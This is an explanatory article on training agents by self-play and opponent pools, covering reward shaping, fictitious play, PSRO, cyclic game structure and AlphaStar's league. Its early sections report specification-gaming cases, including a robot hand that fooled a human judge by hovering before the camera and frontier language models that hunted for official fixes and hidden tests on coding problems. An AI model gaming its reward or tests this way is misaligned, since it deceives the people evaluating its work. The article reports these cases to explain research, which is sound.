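# Training agents by self-play and opponent pools instead of hand-written rewards

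## What replaces the hand-written reward when agents train by competing?

Self-play trains an agent by having it compete against its current version or versions saved earlier in training. In a common extension, the agent also plays separately trained rivals, and the stored set of old versions and rivals forms its opponent pool (some papers say adversarial pool). The agent learns from winning and losing, which is appealing because nobody has to write down what good play looks like. Programs trained this way play chess and Go at a superhuman level, and researchers have also applied self-play to simulated robots and language models.

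Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It chooses actions according to a policy, now usually a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward the agent can expect over an episode, such as one game. The reward is therefore the designers' main means of telling the agent what they want it to do.

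### Why rewards are hard to write

Suppose a simulated humanoid with 17 motorised joints has to learn penalty kicks. If it is rewarded only for scoring, training has nothing to reinforce until it scores, and random joint movements will almost never take it to the ball, let alone get the ball past a goalkeeper. The usual remedy is a shaped reward, a hand-written reward for intermediate behaviour, which might add points for moving towards the ball and staying upright and deduct points for wasted effort. An outcome reward, by contrast, is a single number given at the end that depends only on whether the agent won, drew or lost.

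A shaped reward gives feedback at every step, but each of its terms is somebody's guess about how to do the task. Training optimises those guesses even where they are wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats but score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

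In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gathered about 60 cases of this sort and attributed the boat's behaviour to bad shaping. They point out that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". This roughly means that the designer assigns a value to every state, and the agent's reward is only the change in value from one state to the next. A boat that circles back to its starting point would then lose whatever reward it gained on the way, whereas CoastRunners gave new reward on every lap.

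Dropping the shaping does not close every loophole, because the final result can be hard to specify too. In another case from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Current language models show the same problem on a larger scale. When a model trains on programming problems, it typically receives an outcome reward for passing a test suite. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly all of them looked for it anyway, searching the repository's history for the official fix and the file system for hidden tests.

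Board games avoid much of this difficulty. Checkmate wins a chess game by definition, so an agent that finds a strange way to deliver it has still done what its designers asked. An agent rewarded for capturing pieces might capture plenty and lose. The advantage shrinks when the designers want something other than victory, such as agile movement or sound reasoning, and use the contest to get it, because victory is then a proxy again.

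### What people still write by hand

Training without a hand-written reward still requires someone to write the rules, the condition for winning and, for anything physical, the simulator. In the pure case, nobody writes a score for the behaviour before the game ends. AlphaZero, the chess, shogi and Go program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), is close to that case. Its only reward is the result of the game, scored as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

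Many systems are less pure. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies in four contests, among them sumo wrestling and penalty kicks, with +1,000 points for a win and −1,000 for a loss. To get past the problem of the twitching beginner they started with a shaped reward for things like forward speed and standing, and faded it out:

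$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R$$

Here $s_t$ is the shaped reward at step $t$, $R$ is the result of the contest, which counts only at the final step $T$, and $\alpha_t$ falls steadily to zero. In a typical run the shaped reward was active for only 10–15% of training. The rest of the time the agents learned from results alone, and they picked up tackling, ducking and feinting, although the shaped reward had no terms for these. The scoring of results still included more than winning and losing. Both wrestlers lost 1,000 points if a sumo bout was drawn (presumably to discourage stalling). A successful goalkeeper also received two small hand-written rewards for behaviour, 500 points for having touched the ball and 500 for still being on its feet, because these produced more realistic-looking saves.

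Competition also doesn't protect against bugs in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. If sliding wins matches, training will reinforce it.

### One turn of the training loop

In a two-player game, a single network can play both sides. At each turn the network assigns a probability to each action, and the program samples one action from these probabilities, so less probable actions are sometimes tried. When the game ends, its rules determine the result, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, or 0 for both in a draw. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to make the winner's actions more probable and the loser's less probable. In the simplest version, the adjustment for an action $a$ taken in state $s$ is proportional to $R\,\nabla_\theta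 \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, where $R$ is the result for the player who took the action and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network with parameters $\theta$ gave to that action.

Each update changes the move probabilities only slightly. Suppose the network gives the three legal moves in a position probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, plays the first and wins the game. With a step size of 0.1, a standard update changes the probabilities to about 51.9%, 28.7% and 19.4%. If the network had lost, the first move's probability would have dropped to 48.1%.

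This way of assigning credit is crude, since a blunder in a won game is reinforced as much as the move that rescued it. It works because blunders are more common in lost games than in won ones, and the difference adds up over enough games. Averaging out the noise can take a lot of play, which is partly why Bansal and colleagues collected 409,600 samples for each round of updates.

Finally, the program saves a copy of the updated network, and the next match begins against either the newest version or a stored one. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) fits most of the field into one such scheme: train a policy against opponents sampled from a population, add it to the population, measure how the members perform against each other, and revise the sampling.

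### Why an even match teaches most

An opponent that learns keeps changing the task. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitary version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones produces a game that people have studied for millennia. Leibo and colleagues call the sequence of challenges that learners create for one another an autocurriculum. The more usual phrase is automatic curriculum, meaning that training gets harder because the opponent improves along with the learner.

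How much a match can teach depends on how uncertain its result is. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let $p$ be the learner's probability of winning. The variance of the result is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0475 at $p=0.95$, about a fifth as much. Variance matters here because training programs normally subtract the expected result before updating, so that only the surprise counts. An agent that wins 95% of its games gets a surprise of 0.05 from each win, hardly worth having, and a surprise of −0.95 from each loss, which comes one game in twenty. The average squared surprise is $0.95 \times 0.05^2 + 0.05 \times 0.95^2 = 0.0475$. In an even match every single game brings a surprise of one half. (Scoring +1 and −1 multiplies both variances by four and leaves the ratio alone.)

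The appendix of *GenEnv* (2025), a work on training language-model agents, proves this for the simple kind of update described above. The expected squared size of the update peaks at $p=1/2$, up to constant factors, which remain because the proof bounds the rest of the gradient without fixing it. The effect is stronger for training methods that compare several attempts at one problem, a common practice with language models. If all attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the chance of such a wasted group of $G$ attempts as $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight attempts, that is less than 1% at $p=0.5$ and 66% at $p=0.95$. There is also some experimental support. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) steers training towards problems that a language model solves at a chosen rate, and a target of 0.5 gave the best results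 of those tried.

Self-play automatically gives an agent an opponent of equal skill, whereas training on a fixed set of problems requires someone to estimate their difficulty and keep re-sorting them. In a symmetric game without draws, two identical policies each win exactly half the time, whatever their skill level. This holds only while the opponent is a copy. When Bansal and colleagues trained two agents against each other's newest versions, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked much better. However, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that in this card game, training against the newest version beat training against saved copies, though by only 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points, and also beat training against one fixed scripted opponent.

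Variance measures how strong the training signal is, but a strong signal doesn't guarantee that training leads anywhere useful. Two agents can stay at a 50% win rate forever while cycling through the same few tricks, as players might in rock-paper-scissors. Higher initial variance also doesn't always mean faster learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) constructs a case in which the reward with higher initial variance leads to slower learning, because it first draws the policy towards a mediocre answer, where the variance collapses.

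### Best responses and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is also the easiest game in which to define a perfect competitor. The table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning the two sides' payoffs always add up to zero. Sumo as Bansal and colleagues scored it is not quite zero-sum, since a draw gives both sides a negative payoff. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. For example, the best response to "always rock" is "always paper", which earns a payoff of 1 per game.

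A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability one third. Against that mix, rock, paper and scissors each win, lose and draw a third of the time, for an average score of zero, so neither player gains by changing its policy.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this standard. It is the amount a best-responding opponent can win from the policy beyond the equilibrium value, which is zero here. "Always rock" has an exploitability of 1 per game, and the equal mix has 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, "always paper" wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

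Low exploitability is different from a good record. The equal mix only breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who always plays scissors. If the pool contained only scissors players, "always rock" would win every game, despite having the worst exploitability the game allows.

In large games, nobody can write out the full payoff table, and Zhang and colleagues note that computing an equilibrium is generally intractable. One weaker notion is the ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. Exploitability is just as hard to compute exactly, but researchers can freeze a policy and train a new opponent against it. The amount that opponent wins is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, since a stronger opponent may exist.

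### Who or what decides the result

All of this requires a contest, and most things people want from machines are not contests. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (2020) notes that self-play is hard to apply to robot control tasks that have no natural formulation as a game. Researchers have worked with three kinds of contest, which differ in who or what decides the outcome.

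In games such as chess, poker or simulated sumo, the rules determine the winner, and a program can apply them without judgement.

In one kind of asymmetric contest, a proposer sets tasks and a solver attempts them. Where possible, a program called a verifier checks the answers mechanically. The proposer needs its own reward, but if it gained from every failure by the solver, it could set impossible tasks. The variance argument suggests rewarding it for tasks on which the solver succeeds about half the time. In *SCOPE* (2026), a system for open-ended tasks, the difficulty part of the proposer's reward is highest when the solver's average score is one half, and a filter discards tasks on which the average falls outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8. This formula is itself a hand-written reward, but it grades the difficulty of the task and not the solver's method.

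Many tasks, such as writing an essay or arguing a case, have no mechanical check. The contest then needs a judge, either a person or another model, and an agent wins by getting the judge's vote. Loopholes can be as serious a problem here as they are with hand-written rewards. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it looked to the person watching as if it had grasped it.

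## Why is it not enough to play against the latest copy?

If an agent that always plays rock trains against a copy of itself until it finds the best response, it will end up always playing paper. A second round of training makes it always play scissors, and a third returns it to rock. Each version beats the previous one in every game, so results against the previous version would look like steady progress. Yet every version has the same exploitability of 1 per game.

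The problem remains even when the agent learns in small steps, as it does in real training. Suppose it plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Against a copy of itself, rock earns $s-p$ on average, paper $r-s$ and scissors $p-r$, which add up to zero. One standard update multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is that option's payoff and $\eta$ is a small step size, then divides all three by their sum $Z$ so that they add up to 1. Multiplying leaves the product $rps$ unchanged, because the payoffs add up to zero. Dividing shrinks it, because $e^x \ge 1+x$ and the agent breaks even against its copy, which together make $Z$ greater than 1 unless all three payoffs are zero. But $rps$ is largest at the equilibrium, where each probability is one third. By this measure, an agent that starts away from equilibrium moves further from it with every update,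 and its policy spirals outwards through rock, paper and scissors in turn.

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, call training against only the newest copy naive self-play. They compared it in a simple test environment with schemes that also bring back older versions, and saw policies cycle under more than one scheme. So keeping old copies is not enough by itself to prevent cycling, and a lot depends on how the agent trains against them.

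### Answering the whole history

The oldest remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 as a way to compute the solution of a game. In each round, a player works out how often the opponent has chosen each option across all earlier rounds and plays the best response to that mixture.

If both players start with rock, their histories stay identical. The best response to rock is paper, so both play it next. The history is now half rock and half paper. Against that mixture paper scores 1/2, scissors 0 and rock −1/2, so both players choose paper again. After three rounds paper and scissors tie at 1/3. If the players keep their current choice in a tie, they play paper once more, and then scissors becomes the best response, scoring 1/2 to paper's 1/4. The table continues the calculation and, apart from the second row, shows only the points where the best response changes.

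| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response to this history | Its average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Paper | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Paper | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Scissors | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Rock | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | Paper | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | Scissors | 0.16 |
| 46 | 10 | 15 | 21 | Rock | 0.13 |

The last column is the exploitability of the average policy, the one that chooses each option as often as it appears in the history. It falls towards zero, though not smoothly. Brown conjectured that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, and Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved it the same year. (Brown's own version updated the players' beliefs in a slightly different order from the textbook one, as Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*.)

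The latest policy does not converge. In every round the players choose a single option, a policy with an exploitability of 1, and they stay with each choice for longer than the last. They play paper for three rounds, then scissors for six, rock for nine and paper for twelve. Even after a million rounds, the newest policy would be as exploitable as "always rock". *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) treats convergence of the round-by-round policies as a separate and stronger requirement, and modifies fictitious play to meet it.

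The average also improves slowly. In this example, its exploitability after $n$ rounds is roughly $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, so it stays below 0.01 only after about 6,700 rounds, even though the game has only three options. When a neural network has to learn each best response, a round may require a whole training run.

### Averaging with neural networks

In rock-paper-scissors, averaging means counting. It is less simple in a game with several moves, because different policies reach different positions. Suppose an agent wants to play a half-and-half average of two poker policies. The first plays in such a way that it reaches a certain decision nine times as often as the second. At that decision the average should behave 90% like the first policy, even though the two have equal weight overall. In general, the average policy $\sigma$ in state $s$ is

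$$\sigma(a\mid s) \propto \sum_k \lambda_k\, x_k(s)\, \pi_k(a\mid s)$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the weight of policy $\pi_k$ and $x_k(s)$ is the probability that its own choices allow the game to reach $s$.

*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) used this idea to extend fictitious play to multi-step games. Its exact version keeps the original convergence guarantees, and the computing resources it needs grow in proportion to the size of the game rather than exponentially. A second version, fictitious self-play, learns both the best response and the average from sampled games. Both versions came close to an equilibrium in poker experiments.

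A year later, Heinrich and Silver (2016) introduced the neural version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*. Each agent has two networks and two memories. The first network learns by reinforcement from recent games and approximates a best response to the other players. The second learns to imitate the agent's own best responses from all stages of training, which makes it the average policy. During training, the agent follows the average policy in 90% of games and the best response in the other 10%, and the second network learns only from that 10%.

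That second memory cannot hold every example, so Heinrich and Silver filled it by reservoir sampling, which gives every past example the same chance of being kept, however old it is. When they replaced reservoir sampling with a sliding window that kept only the most recent examples, training diverged.

Neural networks can make cycling worse because they can forget how to beat earlier opponents. A table of counts keeps its old entries, but a network stores all its responses in one shared set of parameters, so the updates that fit it to the current opponent can spoil its replies to an earlier one. If no scissors player has appeared for a while, nothing in the training data maintains the answer to scissors. The game causes cycling even without forgetting, but the two reinforce each other, and when an old strategy returns, the agent may have to learn the reply again.

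Heinrich and Silver also tested a single ordinary learner, the deep Q-network algorithm (DQN) known for playing Atari games, on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They tried 12 combinations of settings, and even the best result was highly exploitable, whereas the two-network agent reached an exploitability of 0.06. Averaging DQN's behaviour over time, as fictitious play might suggest, did not solve the problem. Their explanation is that DQN agents always act on their latest estimates and so generate very similar games in a narrow range of situations, while the two-network agent's slowly changing average policy supplies more varied and stable data.

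In limit Texas hold'em, a poker game people actually play, the two-network agent lost to each of the three best programs from a 2014 competition by 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. That is a strong result for an agent with no built-in knowledge of poker, though it measures performance against three opponents, not exploitability.

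### Separating strength from style

Most games are neither pure rock-paper-scissors nor a simple ladder of ability. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that one can split a game into these two ingredients. Let $\phi(v,w)$ measure how well agent $v$ does against agent $w$, for example its probability of winning minus one half, so that $\phi(v,w)=-\phi(w,v)$. Then

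$$\phi(v,w) = \big[f(v)-f(w)\big] + c(v,w)$$

Here $f(v)$ is the average result of $v$ against the whole population. The difference in brackets is the transitive part, which ranks the agents like a rating. The remainder $c$ is the cyclic part, which averages to zero over the population for every agent.

Suppose A beats B in 75% of games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 60%. If we subtract 50% from each win rate and count a zero for each agent against itself, A's average is $(0+0.25-0.10)/3 = 0.05$, B's is 0 and C's is −0.05. The transitive part therefore gives A an advantage of 5 percentage points over B and 10 over C. The remainder is a cycle of equal advantages, with A 20 points over B, B 20 over C and C 20 over A.

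An agent that starts as C and always moves to the best response to its latest version becomes B, then A, and then C again, the weakest of the three. Balduzzi and colleagues trace this failure to the mistaken assumption that a policy which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption does hold in a purely transitive game, because each win means a higher $f$. In principle, such a game does not need self-play, since training against any fixed opponent has the same solution. Self-play helps there mainly by keeping the matches even.

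The theorem covers symmetric two-player zero-sum games, in which both sides choose from the same set of agents. The split depends on a probability distribution over that set, so adding a few hundred rock players to the population changes every agent's $f$. A nonzero cyclic part doesn't prove that a ring of wins exists. Under the Elo rating formula used in chess, the stronger player is always the favourite, so there is no such ring. The cyclic part is still nonzero if $\phi$ is the winning probability minus one half, though it is zero if $\phi$ is the logarithm of the odds. Balduzzi and colleagues allow both choices. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the same split to preferences between answers from language models, where people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and proves that the split is unique once the distribution is fixed.

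Balduzzi and colleagues also tested self-play in two games with a large cyclic part. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. Under equal training budgets, the final self-play agent did worse than the populations built by three pool-based methods. When they instead evaluated all the agents that self-play had produced as one population, it still came last in the other game but slightly outperformed two of the three methods in Blotto. In Blotto, self-play had therefore found useful policies that were missing from the final agent.

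### The spinning top

The size of the cyclic part may depend on how well the agents play. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that games people play for enjoyment share the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for strength, and width for the number of different styles that beat one another in cycles at that strength. The shape is narrow at the upper end because few styles survive expert play, and at the lower end because losing to everybody takes some skill. It is widest in the middle, where there are a great many styles.

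Part of the argument is a proof that these games contain extremely long cycles. The proof uses a set of Go programs, each with its own number. In the opening, each program places its stones on its own half of the board in a pattern that encodes its number. Both programs then look up the winner in a shared table, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a single ring in which each program beats the next. There are enough opening patterns to encode about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies. Nobody would play this way, so the proof establishes that the cycles exist, but not that an agent trained to win would run into them.

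The evidence for the spinning-top shape comes from samples of agents. For small games such as Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents per game from search programs that looked different distances ahead, including some that tried to lose. They found the shape in all of these games. They also found it in StarCraft II, but those agents came from an existing training project, AlphaStar, and they warn that the shape reflects how that project produced its agents as well as the game. Blotto did not fit, because stronger players had to mix more styles. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, did not fit either, so we can't assume that every game with hidden information has a narrow top.

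The width determines how many opponents a pool needs. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option, dynamite, that beats the other three. If each round of training stops at any policy that beats the current opponent, an agent that plays only its latest copy can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever without discovering dynamite. If the agent instead trains against a pool containing all three, dynamite is the only option that beats every member.

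Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version for games that fall into layers, where everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. Each new agent must beat every member of the pool, and then replaces one of them. This guarantees progress if the pool is at least as large as the widest layer. Once a member is above that layer, the pool only needs to be as large as the layer of its strongest member, so the required size shrinks as the agents improve. The proof assumes that training always finds a policy that beats the whole pool when one exists. Real games also don't divide so cleanly into layers, and finding the width of the widest layer would mean going through the entire game tree. The result is more useful for explaining why pools work than for choosing their size.

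Simulations by Czarnecki and colleagues support this. They started with the weakest agents in each sample and repeatedly replaced the oldest pool member with the weakest agent that beat the pool on average. Small pools went round in cycles, but pools above a critical size, which differed between games, reached the strongest agents in almost every experiment. No pool was large enough in an artificial game where agents beat each other only in cycles, while a single opponent was enough in one where agents were simply ranked by strength. The simulations selected agents from a finished table of results instead of training neural networks, so they don't account for forgetting.

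### When the latest copy is enough

If cycles are so common, why did some programs that trained against their latest copy not get stuck in them? TD-Gammon reached world-class backgammon in the 1990s by playing against itself, and AlphaZero trained against its newest network. In the card game Big 2, the newest version was a slightly better training opponent than saved ones.

Playing against the latest copy can be enough in games of perfect information, such as chess, where both players see the whole state of the game. Heinrich and Silver note that repeatedly taking exact best responses to the latest policy reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games of this kind. In a position where one move decides the game, the best move doesn't depend on what the opponent would do elsewhere, so once a player has it right it stays right. The best moves one step earlier depend only on those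 final moves, so they settle next, and correct play spreads backwards to the opening. This argument fails when information is hidden. In poker, the right call depends on how often the opponent would have bluffed with other cards, and the right bluffing rate depends in turn on how often the opponent calls.

The huge cycles in Go are consistent with this, because they consist of policies that beat one another but need not be exact best responses. An exact best response has to choose well in every position, including positions neither player currently reaches. No program computes one for Go, and training a network on sampled games doesn't guarantee one.

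In the picture of the spinning top, a program that searches through future moves, or that starts by imitating skilled humans, begins high up, where there are fewer styles to cover. Czarnecki and colleagues found some support for this in tic-tac-toe, where the length of cycle that their construction guarantees fell rapidly as the players searched deeper. They also place several famous systems on the spinning top according to how elaborate their opponent pools were. To do so, they assume that the hypothesis is true and that each project found nearly the best possible agent, so the placement can't count as evidence for the hypothesis.

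A designer can also change the learning rule so that the latest policy converges, as researchers did in programs for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Another option is to keep the latest copy as the main opponent but include older ones. According to Hernandez and colleagues, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, faced its newest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest.

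The Big 2 result is harder to interpret because either policy, even the one with the higher win rate, could have a serious weakness that the test opponents did not exploit.

### Two players, zero sum

Robinson's theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games. The lecture notes *Fictitious Play* list other cases in which the procedure converges, including games with two players and two options each, and potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its own policy. But the procedure does not always converge. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley constructed a non-zero-sum game with two players and three options each, in which the runs lengthen so quickly that even the averages never settle.

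An equilibrium policy is also less useful in games with more than two players. In a two-player zero-sum game, it guarantees at least the equilibrium value whatever the opponent does. With three players there is no such guarantee, because the other two can change their policies together and because a policy from one equilibrium may do badly against policies from another.

The geometric results have the same limit. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude contests between a proposer and a solver because the two roles are not interchangeable. Czarnecki and colleagues handle a milder asymmetry, such as moving first in chess, by having each pair of agents play twice and swap sides, but this works only if every agent can play both sides.

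## How is an opponent pool built, and how are opponents chosen from it?

A training program that keeps old versions of the learner as opponents needs rules for when to save a copy, how many to keep, which one the learner plays next and which one to delete. ML-Agents, a toolkit from the company Unity for training video game characters, lets developers set all of these. With the default values in Unity's *Training Configuration File*, the process works as follows.

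1. The learner plays and updates its policy. After every 20,000 training steps, the program saves a frozen copy.
2. The program keeps the ten newest copies and deletes the oldest whenever it saves another.
3. Half the time, the learner plays against the latest version. Otherwise the program draws one of the stored copies.
4. The opponent plays for 10,000 steps without learning, and then the program draws again.

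If the two sides have different roles, such as strikers and a goalkeeper, only one side learns at a time, and the learning side switches every 100,000 steps.

These settings trade variety against stability. *Training intelligent adversaries using self-play with ML-Agents* (Cohen, 2020) illustrates the problem with a tennis game. Different opponents return the same shot at different angles and speeds, so a change of opponent looks to the learner like a change in the physics. Keeping one opponent for a while makes learning steadier, but if that opponent stays too long, the learner fits its play to it and may lose to the next. Saving copies further apart makes the pool more varied, but the learner may then need more training to beat every opponent in it.

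Deleting the oldest copy can also cause the learner to lose its ability to beat early versions of itself. Ten copies reach back only 200,000 steps, so by the end of a default run of 500,000 steps, the program has deleted every copy from the first 300,000.

Unity's developers needed less reward design with self-play. Cohen reports that earlier releases needed significant reward engineering before agents could learn tennis or soccer reliably. In the self-play version of soccer, an agent gains 1 point when its team scores and loses 1 when it concedes. It also loses 0.0003 at every time step, to encourage it to attack. The developers redesigned the soccer environment at the same time, so self-play may not be the only reason the rewards could be simpler.

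Keeping past opponents is older than deep learning. In competitive coevolution, programs reproduce by beating rivals that are also evolving, and these populations can cycle through strategies too. *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (Rosin and Belew, 1997) added a "hall of fame". This method saved strong individuals from earlier generations and tested new ones against a sample of them as well as against current rivals. Unlike Unity's window, a hall of fame keeps its oldest members.

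### Letting results decide who plays

Drawing opponents evenly from a pool favours the style the program saved most often. If nine of ten stored copies play rock and the tenth plays scissors, the agent spends 90% of its games practising against rock.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that chooses opponents by how the stored policies do against one another. The pool starts with a policy that acts at random. The program plays the stored policies against each other and records the average results in a table. It then solves the table as a small game, like rock-paper-scissors, to get a mixture of policies. Next it trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture, adds the result to the pool, fills in the missing table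 entries and repeats the process. The "oracle" is the training step, which produces an approximate best response to the mixture.

The three agents from the earlier example can serve for a worked round. A beats B in 75% of games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 60%. In a cycle of three, each agent's share of the equilibrium mixture is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, measured in percentage points above 50%. The margin is 25 points for B over C, 10 for C over A, and 25 for A over B. The shares of A, B and C are therefore 25/60, 10/60 and 25/60, and each agent wins half its games against that mixture.

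Suppose training against the mixture produces a policy D that beats A in 55% of games, B in 40% and C in 70%. D wins 58.75% of games against the mixture, which is 8.75 points above even, so the old pool had a weakness at least that large. The program adds D to the pool and solves the larger table.

| Win rate of row against column | A | B | C | D | Share before D | Share after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
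| A | 50% | 75% | 40% | 45% | 41.7% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 50% | 75% | 60% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| C | 60% | 25% | 50% | 30% | 41.7% | 0% |
| D | 55% | 40% | 70% | 50% | – | 62.5% |

C drops out of the mixture because its small edge over A no longer makes up for its heavy losses to B and D. The next policy will meet D in 62.5% of its games. Saving a second copy of D would not change that, because the two copies would split the 62.5%, so the method avoids the problem of the nine rock players. A mixture is an equilibrium of the full game if no possible policy can win more than half its games against it. Failing to find a winning policy in practice does not prove that the mixture is an equilibrium, because training may have missed one.

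Several older schemes are PSRO with a different rule for setting the shares. If every game is played against the newest stored policy, each policy is a best response to the one before. Giving all stored policies equal shares produces fictitious play. The equilibrium shares used above produce the double oracle algorithm, which always reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player games if every best response is exact. It may have to add every option in the game first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

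Lanctot and colleagues were wary of using the equilibrium alone. A policy with a share of zero, like C, gets no games, so later policies could lose the ability to beat it. Later policies also never practise in situations that no equilibrium policy reaches. The researchers therefore spread a fixed part of the games evenly over the whole pool. In experiments on Leduc hold'em poker, spreading 40% evenly gave the lowest exploitability of the values they tried. In the example above, this would guarantee every policy at least 10% of the games.

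In these experiments, PSRO won more against fixed opponents than Heinrich and Silver's two-network fictitious play agent, but it ended up more exploitable. Its exploitability fell faster at first, then levelled off. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the two-network agent learns a more accurate average policy for decisions late in a hand, whereas PSRO picks one whole policy at the start of the game. PSRO's policies, however, have trained specifically to exploit flaws in other players.

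They also measured how closely agents adapt to the opponent they train with. In laser tag, a simple game in which a player scores a point by tagging the other with a beam, they repeated the same training with different random seeds and then swapped opponents between runs. When agents that had trained only against each other played opponents from another run, the two players' combined score fell by 34% on the smallest map and by 72% on the largest. For agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO, it fell by 5.5% and 15%. The larger drops show that the first set of agents had learned habits that worked mainly with the opponent they trained with. They don't show who would win, because a player loses no points when tagged.

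### AlphaStar's league

The best-known opponent pool is the league that DeepMind built for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Players then gather resources and build armies, seeing only what their own units can see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible choices at each step at roughly $10^{26}$ and describes a vast space of strategies that beat one another in cycles.

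AlphaStar first learned to predict human players' actions from recorded games, and every agent in the league began as a copy of this imitator. The agents' main reward then came from the result of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training also penalized the agents whenever their action probabilities differed from the imitator's, so human play continued to influence them. In part of the training, the program gave an agent a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which to construct buildings, and rewarded it for following that strategy.

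Vinyals and colleagues thought this was necessary because an agent rewarded only for winning would probably never find out that aircraft can be good. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well.

The league had twelve learners of three kinds, all of which added frozen copies of themselves from time to time. By the end it contained almost 900 players.

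| Learner | Number | Training opponents | Reset to the imitator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents, and past players of every kind, with difficult ones more often | No |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Current main agents only | Periodically |
| League exploiter | 6, two per race | Past players of every kind, with difficult ones more often | Periodically |

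The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to keep, and main exploiters look for weaknesses in them. A main exploiter might discover that the main agents cannot cope with a very early attack, for example. Once a frozen copy of that exploiter enters the league, the main agents lose to it, so the program picks it as their opponent more often until they learn a defence. The exploiter need not be a good all-round player. After a reset, it starts again from ordinary human-like play, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness. League exploiters, which main exploiters do not target, look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

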